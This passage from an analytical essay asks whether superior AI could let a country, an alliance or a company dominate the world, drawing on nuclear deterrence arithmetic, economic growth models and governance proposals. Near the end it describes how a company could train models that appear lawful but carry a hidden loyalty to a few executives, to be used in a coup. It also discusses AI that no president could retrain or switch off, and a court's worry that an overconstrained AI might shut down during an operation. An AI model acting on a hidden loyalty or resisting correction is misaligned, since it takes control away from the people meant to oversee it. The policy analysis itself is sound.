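| United States, deployed | 1,770 | about 89 |
| Russia, deployed (higher estimate) | 1,718 | about 86 |
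| Russia, deployed (lower estimate) | 1,530 | about 77 |
| China, total | 620 | 31 |

The American figure and the higher Russian one come from the Congressional Research Service, and the lower Russian one comes from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status*. The Chinese total is an estimate by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. It is not limited to deployed warheads, so China's remainder could be smaller if many of its warheads are in storage.

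The warheads on a submarine survive or are destroyed together. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) gives figures that imply up to 96 warheads on each of Russia's newest submarines. An attack that destroyed the entire deployed force except for one of these submarines, fully loaded, would eliminate about 94 percent of the deployed warheads. The 96 left would each have a yield of about 100 kilotons, more than six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

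Interception would reduce the damage, but only near-perfect interception would prevent it. If Russia launched all 86 remaining warheads and the attacker stopped 90 percent, about nine would get through. Even with an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, the attacker would face a 58 percent chance that at least one got through. Some of the 86 would fail or never receive a launch order, but an attacker could not rely on that.

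Experts disagree about how much these surviving weapons matter. Many academics think a first strike is pointless unless it removes almost every weapon, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be devastating. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, an AI that could reduce the likely retaliation would strengthen American threats even if it could not prevent retaliation entirely.

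*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a strike has a positive expected value. Let *π* be the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, which is different from the share of weapons it destroys. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attack. The expected value is positive if *πV* is greater than (1 − *π*)*D* + *I*. If *π* is 50 percent and the cost of the attack is negligible, winning must be worth more than the damage from retaliation. If *π* is 95 percent, winning need be worth only about a nineteenth as much as the damage.

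A leader who trusted that formula might accept a 5 percent risk of national ruin in return for dominating the world. Deterrence at such odds would depend on leaders being more cautious than the formula, and on nobody being able to establish that *π* really is 95 percent. It would also depend on what leaders value. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says, in a reply to a reader, that actors who care mainly about the long-term future, or who can easily rebuild, are willing to strike with a smaller advantage. An AI with backup copies of itself might fear the loss of cities much less than an elected government would.

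### The years it takes to build

Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient AI lead, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI early in the leader's preparations and could use it to strengthen its own forces before the leader was ready to strike. To prevent this, the leader would have to widen its lead considerably or build much faster than Pimpale expects.

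Defenders also have slow programmes. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had made its first deployment. This is a thought experiment about research, and somebody would still have to manufacture and deploy the new sensors, but it shows how a submarine fleet could become vulnerable faster than its owner could replace it.

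A very fast takeoff would be most dangerous if its military effects were hard to see. Rivals would notice millions of new sensors in the oceans or a huge missile defence programme, and would have time to respond. They might not notice if a government suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already had. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is how fast AI progresses relative to how fast other states adapt, and he accepts that there could be dangerous periods. But he expects testing, planning and political approval to lag behind the technology, particularly for an attack that must work the first time.

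A rival that sees its deterrent eroding could build more missiles, keep its forces on higher alert, seek a treaty, sabotage the leader's AI or strike before its deterrent is gone. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. A leading military power might also attack before it lost the upper hand if it expected others to develop truly effective missile defences, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

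Horowitz (2026) argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account.

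### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not take over the world. How relevant this is to AI depends on whether it could have done so. According to figures the government later declassified, it had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready for use, because a specialist team needed about two days to assemble each one. In 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them.

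In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attacks would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by themselves make the country surrender. They also would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore have retaliated with its army, even though it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

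The monopoly also gave Washington little power to compel the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. Moscow refused, went on to consolidate communist rule in Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they supplied the city by air until the blockade ended in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged the Soviets from attacking the aircraft, which is far less than dictating their policy.

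Winter-Levy attributes the decision not to strike to political and moral restraint. American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to fight another war or be the aggressor. But they also lacked the means to win quickly, so we cannot tell from these years how much the restraint mattered. The 1950s are a better test. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says that the United States briefly had nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm the Soviet Union without suffering serious retaliation, and still did not attack. This is evidence of restraint, but it comes from one democracy, and we can infer little from it about how a dictator or an AI would behave.

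A modern AI leader would begin in a worse position than the United States did in 1945, because its main rivals already have nuclear weapons, though it might improve its position much faster. It would also find it harder to judge its position relative to those rivals. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute doubts that superintelligence will leave any comparable trace. A leader might therefore fail to recognize a temporary advantage in time to use it, and a rival might panic even if the leader had no such advantage.

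### Power over rivals that keep their weapons

Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival much better than its influence. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. A country with superior AI could repeatedly win wars like that one. If China had the lead, the United States might be safe from invasion but unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The leader would gain far more influence than any state has today, but would not completely dominate the world.

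The leader could also try to weaken a nuclear rival through many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests combining conventional military superiority with deniable attacks on the rival's economy and AI-driven persuasion of its leaders. But nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear war, and the rival's AI advisers might expose the manipulation.

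The essay argues that China could use its own AI to keep improving its deterrent, so the United States probably could not undermine it. Smaller nuclear powers look much easier to disarm or coerce. Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its economy and other weapons will become obsolete and that it will eventually collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. North Korea is a reason to doubt that forecast, because it has kept both its government and its bombs despite being far poorer than its enemies for decades.

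## A country that outgrows the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate the world without disarming or defeating anyone. If its economy grew much faster than any other, it could end up producing nearly everything, while its rivals kept their territory and governments but hardly mattered. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The leader would not have to act aggressively or break any international norm, so its rivals might never see an obvious moment to resist. Davidson sets aside whether they would use force anyway, and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

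### How a bigger economy could pull away

Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative sizes, as do rival AI projects. If one economy produces 60 units a year, another produces 40, and both grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one still accounts for 60 percent of the total after fifty years.

With AGI, a country could use its output to make more workers. Today a company can buy more machines, but it cannot manufacture people to operate them. If AI and robots could do all the work, including building more robots, the workforce and the factories could expand together. Each improvement in technology would then shorten the time output takes to double again, so growth would become superexponential. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

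He illustrates the effect with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the time in years, and *k* is a constant for how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If *k* is 0.001, an economy with an output of 60 starts out growing at 6 percent a year, and one with an output of 40 at 4 percent.

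| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. By year 16.5 the larger economy doubles in a month, and two months later the equation gives it infinite output. As with the runaway AI project, growth has to stop before then and the follower catches up, here eight years and four months later. The leader would therefore dominate only temporarily unless it used those years to make its position permanent, perhaps by claiming resources in space.

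The equation leaves out trade, copying, war and shortages of land or raw materials, and it treats roads, chips and robots as a single product. It also gives both countries the same *k*. The smaller economy could offset its disadvantage in size with a higher *k*, perhaps by investing more of its income or being better organised. If its *k* were 0.0015, both economies would start at 6 percent growth and their shares would stay at 60 and 40 throughout.

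### Trade, and the need for half the world's output

Countries that trade with one another grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, the equation would apply to two economies, one with 25 percent of world output and the other with 75 percent. After 13 years, the American share would be about 1 percent.

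Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a country could outgrow the rest only if it first produced more than half of world output. Above that level, it could stop trading and still pull ahead, so it could demand favourable terms from anyone who wanted to keep trading with it.

He thinks an AI lead could lift a country over the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70 percent of the total. The same rise would give China about two thirds.

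The comparison with Britain favors the leader. Britain's rise took four centuries, much longer than the Industrial Revolution, and even then it produced less than a tenth of the world's output. A country starting at 25 percent of world output would have to outproduce all the other large economies combined, and they would probably be using AI too.

A group of allies could more easily reach half of world output. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, but only 35.5 percent without the EU. Even the larger bloc's majority is so narrow that it would take a long time to matter. With *k* at 0.001 in the equation, a bloc with 50.5 percent is less than five months ahead of a rival bloc with 49.5 percent. It would not reach a 90 percent share until its output was doubling every nine days, whereas an economy that started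 with 60 percent would reach that share when its output was doubling about every six months.

### Suppliers the leader cannot easily replace

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised companies in several countries, including ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips.

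Davidson replies that a leader might accept the lost output. He imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards. Its output would return to its earlier level in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or about 11 days if it doubled every week. He thinks it more likely that the leader would separate from its suppliers gradually, so that its output never fell, or negotiate a deal that let it pull ahead without a break in trade.

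The reply assumes everybody's losses would be similar. A leader that depended on a few foreign monopolies could lose much more than countries that still traded with them. A supplier like ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and sell to the runner-up in AI instead. The leader might try to buy the company or hire away its staff, but building the same specialised production would probably still take months.

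### Whether rivals can copy fast enough

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped others reproduce the model, because the company published a graph showing that o1 did better when it had more computing power to answer each question.

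A government could try to keep new technology at home, but it would have to stop spies and hackers as well as ordinary sales. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and they can take apart any robot or chip they can buy. Each sale makes the American seller richer and usually benefits the foreign buyer. But the buyer's country also learns something about how to make the product, and the seller has no reason to take that into account. The government would therefore have to forbid many deals that both companies wanted.

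Davidson also expects much of the new production to take place outside the leading country. People will still have to build the robots that AI designs, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. But a country doesn't always benefit from the factories on its soil. European companies built mines, plantations and railways across Africa and Asia, and the people who lived there often received little of the wealth.

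Critics of the diffusion objection apply Kokotajlo's point about leaks and spying to copying products, which also happens at human speed. Suppose AI makes the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, while foreign engineers still need two years to take a product apart, understand it and make their own. By the time they finish, the leader has made what used to be 200 years of progress, and their copy is obsolete. Spying might also become harder, because once AI systems do all the secret work, there may be no employees for a foreign agency to recruit.

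This reply works best if only the leader has powerful AI. If its rivals have equally good systems, AI can speed up copying as well, and the two years might shrink to about a week. Copiers also have more to go on than original researchers, since they can examine a finished product. A rival whose AI was six months behind would fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how much the leader's AI had improved in that time. Rivals would have longer to catch up if the rapid gains in AI software ended years before the growth in factories did.

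Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doubts that the United States would make that effort against other democracies, because it would make Americans poorer in the short term and conflict with many of their values. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI systems might have fewer reservations. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

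### The danger of setting a precedent

Potential members might refuse to join a bloc that could outgrow the rest of the world, because part of the bloc could later outgrow them. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

Davidson gives four reasons why the bloc might go ahead:

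- Its members might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology might hold them together, and no smaller group might find an equally strong cause.
- They might use AI to make binding promises never to split again.
- The bloc might be a single country, whose government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

He finds the second and fourth most persuasive. The fourth assumes the government stays in charge. If a few owners controlled most of the AI and robots, they might no longer need the rest of the population, and the government might not be able to stop them from leaving everyone else behind.

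### Diffusion against feedback in a formal model

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, weighs these feedback loops against diffusion in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). The model has a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use can improve the technology, better technology can encourage wider use, and the income from both can pay for more hardware. Diffusion and imitation shrink the gaps between the two.

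Diffusion that would close a gap in either technology or use alone can fail when the two gaps reinforce each other. In the simplest version of the model, with plentiful hardware and fast investment, a lead can grow even if each gap would shrink without reinforcement. This happens when *βρ* is greater than *λₓλ_z*. Here *β* measures how much wider use improves the technology, *ρ* measures how much better technology widens use, and the two *λ* terms measure how fast the gaps close without reinforcement. With the fastest closing rates in the model, −0.30 and −0.36, *λₓλ_z* is about 0.11. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.4, *βρ* is 0.16, so the lead grows.

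Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In 20 to 24 percent of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the two economies tended back towards parity. In another 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the gap was on course to widen, but after twenty years the leader was still only about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the lead faded.

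These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. About five in eight simulations began with a self-reinforcing technology lead, as would occur in an intelligence explosion. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Even the fastest diffusion assumed would take more than two years to halve a technology gap. AI methods have sometimes spread much faster, as when DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

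The simulations also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A strong campaign to restrict the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Keeping the leader's products out of other countries' markets prevented that gap in only 19 percent of the cases without an explosion and 1 percent of those with one. Acting earlier helped most in the cases with an intelligence explosion, but even then the strongest restrictions worked only about a quarter of the time.

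### Who might lead an industrial explosion

The country with the best AI may not be able to build the most. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories replicate without them, and finally machines build products atom by atom.

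In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast such an economy might grow. He concludes that output would double roughly once a year if labour were free, even under heavy regulation. If that rate held, a six-month head start would make a country's industry only about 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been. A short lead in AI would therefore produce industrial dominance only if growth became much faster than Binder's estimate or the country already had a large industrial base.

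China has that base. *Economic Competition with China* (2026), a set of slides from the US National Defense University, reports that China's share of global manufacturing value added equals that of the United States and the European Union combined. If that means Chinese industry is about twice the size of American industry, the United States would have to start growing at Binder's pace a year before China just to match it.

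The research firm Rhodium Group compared China with a group of advanced economies it calls the G7+. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, and leads in energy. The G7+ dominates semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications, and has a slight edge in communications networks. They rate the two sides as equal in AI models, although released American models are some months ahead. Robots and factories would need nearly all of these inputs, so either side could slow the other in an early industrial explosion.

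Chinese leaders may not be trying to reach AGI first. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that their goal is to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. So far AI use is more common in the US, where Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age people used it, compared with 15.4 percent in China (CSIS, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*). Because of its larger population, China still had about 150 million users to America's 58 million.

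Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an authoritarian state could still win the race to expand industry after losing the race to AGI. Such a government could more easily seize land, override local objections and direct investment into factories. A democracy might prefer slower growth to protect its landscape or its workers, but Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable, because any country that doesn't slow down pulls ahead.

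The two Forethought researchers also discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. The comparison works only if the extra output comes from better technology. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings, which would imply a 90-year lead, but Britain is not that far behind in technology.

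### What middle powers could bargain for

Countries such as Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have little chance of building the best AI themselves, but the United States may need their chips, factories and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. In return, these countries could demand access to the best American models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and similar access for their armed forces. The AI companies would have reason to agree, since more customers mean more revenue.

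Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. A model creates little value without factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of those are outside the United States. If competition kept AI cheap, much of the profit would go to the owners of those inputs. An AI monopoly could charge far more, or refuse to sell to anyone who might use its systems to copy American products.

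To bargain effectively, a middle power also needs an alternative to the United States. The obvious one is China, which might offer its own AI to countries that Washington had cut off. The threat to switch would be more credible if Chinese models were nearly as good, but switching might only replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Middle powers would also have to act early, because the United States would need them less as it built its own robots and chip factories.

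A more ambitious idea is to ask the United States to build its superintelligence so that it refuses to attack other countries or violate their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked, and other governments would have less reason to sabotage its data centres or threaten nuclear war. But the promise would be reliable only if no future president could retrain, replace or switch off the system. The United States would have to give an AI permanent control over part of its foreign policy, and outside inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could take that control back. Giving AI systems that role gradually might be easier to accept, but it would leave other countries unprotected for longer.

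### Turning AGI into power

A country with far superior AI and a much larger economy would still have to turn them into influence over others. Sytsma cautions that economic dominance does not by itself mean the ability to coerce. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues similarly that AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that converting it into power might prove unworkable in some areas.

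Stokes identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, the first of which is economic growth and productive capacity. Growth depends on much more than having the best model. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* points to labour markets, public finances and a society's readiness to adopt AI, and concludes that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most. If much of the new production is in other countries, their governments can also tax it.

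The second is influence over the global information environment. A country whose AI answers most of the world's questions could shape what people believe, but other governments could block that AI or promote a competing one, as China has long done with American websites. The third is new military capabilities. These take time to build and test, and a nuclear-armed rival might still be able to retaliate.

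The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which the country that built AGI might itself lose power. The harm might spread to other countries, so a rival could not count on benefiting. Its severity would depend partly on what the country had put its AI systems in charge of.

The fifth is political change. Rapid automation could cause unemployment or unrest, weakening a country just as its economy took off. A government could use some of the new wealth to support people who lost their jobs, and Stokes recommends preparing such programmes in advance. A rival that adopted AGI later might face the same upheaval.

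The right policy for each government depends on who has AGI. CNAS considers four phases: the United States and China are both still pursuing it, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. These phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or in secret. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

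## A company that controls the leading AI

A company may well build the first superintelligence, since private firms already make the strongest AI models. But a company has no army or territory, and it answers to a government that has both. To dominate the world, it would have to beat its foreign rivals and also outgrow, capture or escape that government. Its main advantage over a country is that a single management team can decide what to build, sell and keep secret.

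In an appendix to his Forethought essay on countries that outgrow the world, Davidson considers whether a company could do the same. He thinks it probably could not, but finds the idea "surprisingly plausible".

### Davidson's two steps

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable AI that anyone can build. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors and rapidly improving its algorithms. It could then buy most of the world's AI chips, either because its demonstrations attracted more investment or because better algorithms let it earn more from each chip. It might also sabotage its competitors or lobby for rules that hampered them. To keep the monopoly for months or years, it would have to fight antitrust cases and make the government too reliant on its services to risk disrupting them.

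A company that succeeded would control almost all of the world's mental work, counting both people and AI systems and adjusting for quality. It would still need machines and factories to turn that work into goods, so Davidson's second step is to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another company catches up. Davidson estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so buying half of it at $1 trillion a year would take two centuries.

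The company would instead have to build capital that reproduces itself, such as robots that make more robots and factories. Davidson generously supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before its lead runs out. If the stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. Slower doubling could leave the company far behind, even if the rest of the world did not grow at all.

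| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

Davidson estimated that each doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. At that pace the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, so he bet against it.

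Davidson later became less confident, after a reader asked why he had used the doubling time from immediately after AGI. In the comments on the Forethought essay, he explains that he had expected other countries, once they had AGI too, to own more factories than the company, learn more from running them and improve their technology faster. But he had not accounted for how much more the company might learn from each robot if its AI were far smarter. He now starts from the end of the software intelligence explosion, because the company's AI then stops pulling ahead and others can match it. By that point the company would have much better AI than when it first reached AGI, and would have spent more months running robot experiments.

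In the version Davidson considers perhaps the most plausible, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double in about a month at first, then faster. If every doubling took a month, the company would end up with $16 trillion, or 4 percent of the total. If each doubling took 13 percent less time than the one before, eleven would fit into the six months and the company would reach $512 trillion. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly growth accelerates, which nobody can measure until such robots are built, but Davidson would still bet against the company.

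Robots may arrive too late for the company to dominate. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, AI will probably automate physical work after mental work, because physical tasks are more varied, data about them are expensive to collect, and machines have to cope with real-world obstacles. The amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, but the company would need to reach that speed within months, while it still had the best AI.

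The company would also need help from existing manufacturers. Suppliers such as ASML would have at least as much bargaining power over a company as over a country, because a company could not respond with export controls or military threats. But the spread of its technology would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company could decide not to sell it.

All these figures assume that no government intervenes. Davidson thinks the company's own government would have very strong reasons to intervene, because factories on that scale could also produce weapons. The factories would be impossible to hide.

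### How an AGI project could become a world government

A company might not need most of the world's factories to dominate if its AI gave it power in other ways. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows when its written rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the first AGI and every system that AGI built. After a large intelligence explosion, those systems would be superintelligent, and the project might be able to build an army quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed, sabotage competing AI projects and claim the resources of space. It could choose to give power back, for example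 by releasing its models to everybody, but nobody else could make it do so.

Forethought considers a private company less likely to become a world government than a government project or an alliance of governments. The company's home government starts with far more force and can monitor the company and take control of it once it looks too powerful. A government project has no such authority over it, although other countries could demand a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. An alliance would be harder to pressure because it would have more force and fewer enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

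The possibility of government intervention makes a company less likely to rule the world, but it does not make a single ruler much less likely. A government that seized the leading company would control its AI as well as an army and intelligence services, which the company lacked. If the AI's lead was large enough, the government would then dominate instead of the company.

If a company did get that far, very few people might share its power. Nobody has designed or tested corporate boards for governing a country. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make that person a dictator. If it was supposed to obey the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them. Even if everyone followed the company's rules, its largest shareholders would hold the power. Forethought also expects the state to take over a private project eventually, hastily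 and without involving other countries.

For these reasons it tentatively prefers a project run from the start by a coalition of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A project that included every country would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and the United States might go ahead alone instead. A global project might also become authoritarian itself. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

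Forethought adds that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from the first step away from autocracy. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from there to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only 80. This argument works if diversity depends on the ratio, but by head count the second step is much larger, since it adds 7.9 billion people.

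Each member of the coalition would have a fixed number of votes, so that no country could gain power by creating many digital citizens. Larger countries would get more votes, because with one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much say per person as the United States. The first agreement would expire after a set number of years, as an early agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and members could then design a permanent system with the help of AI. The coalition would give other countries major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the model or attack the project.

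These proposals address only the risk that an AGI project becomes a world government. Forethought does not claim that a multilateral project would be best overall. Negotiating one could also take up much of the time in which it would matter.

### Capturing a state from inside

A company could also gain the power of a state by taking over its government. Coup leaders normally need soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and any of those people can refuse. If AI systems did most of the work of these groups, whoever controlled the AI could stage a coup without human supporters.

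The company that supplied a government's AI would be well placed to stage a coup. Its engineers could train the models to follow the law in public but obey a few executives at a critical moment, and every ministry and military unit would then be using copies with the same hidden loyalty. Inspectors might discover this loyalty if they could examine the training process. A president or general could attempt the same by ordering a company to supply AI that obeyed only them, so a strong government does not necessarily protect against an AI-enabled coup.

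Secrecy would make either plot easier. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

The leading companies acknowledge the danger of concentrated power. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic has instructed its model Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If a model reliably refused, anyone attempting this would lack the AI workforce they needed. But a company can retrain its model or keep a private version without the restriction, so outsiders would have to check the systems the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

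A company might also take control through a legal process. One commenter on the Forethought essay imagines the leading company persuading Washington to merge the country's AI computing into one project to beat China. The fine print would put that company's models and executives in charge. Other AI firms would lose their chips, and the public might think the government, rather than the leading company, had taken over the industry.

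### Making governments dependent

If governments couldn't function without a company's services, the company could gain power over them without superintelligence or a coup. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, includes one in which this happens to Europe. In it, five American companies dominate AI, and their systems can handle long projects but still need human supervision.

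In the scenario, the American president effectively bars cloud companies in early 2027 from hosting the training of large open-weight models, even abroad. The European Union responds with surprise audits and bigger fines for American technology firms, and two of the five companies suspend their European operations. All five also informally agree to divide the world market and keep newcomers out. By 2028, European office workers depend on the companies' products and have no good alternative. When the three remaining companies hint that they might leave too, the European Commission refuses to give in. The three start suspending services within weeks, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running.

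CFG calls this ending "Silicon blackmail" and gives the same scenario a second ending in which the threat fails. In that second ending, Europe finishes a large computing centre and a European company trains a competitive model. One American firm leaves and the other four stay. In both endings, the companies' power depends on whether their customers can switch to another supplier.

Events since then make the first ending less likely. That ending puts Chinese developers more than a year behind in early 2027, but in late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models trail by only months. A European government that distrusted these models could still run them on its own computers in an emergency. The companies in the scenario also do not rule anybody, since the Commission keeps its laws, though enforcing them has severe consequences for it. The companies also need the American government's support,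 so Washington could end the standoff by changing its policy.

### Whether governments would step in

American law gives the government many ways to control a company without owning it. Bostrom gives the example of defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, whose main customer is the government. It places officials in their factories and limits what they may share with foreigners. It can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill its orders first. AI companies could be even easier political targets than arms makers, because they may earn huge profits, employ relatively few people and be blamed when others lose their jobs.

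The most serious confrontation so far began with a military contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a national security risk to its supply chain.

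Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic under two laws and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company. President Donald Trump banned its products throughout the government. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained AI might shut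 down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

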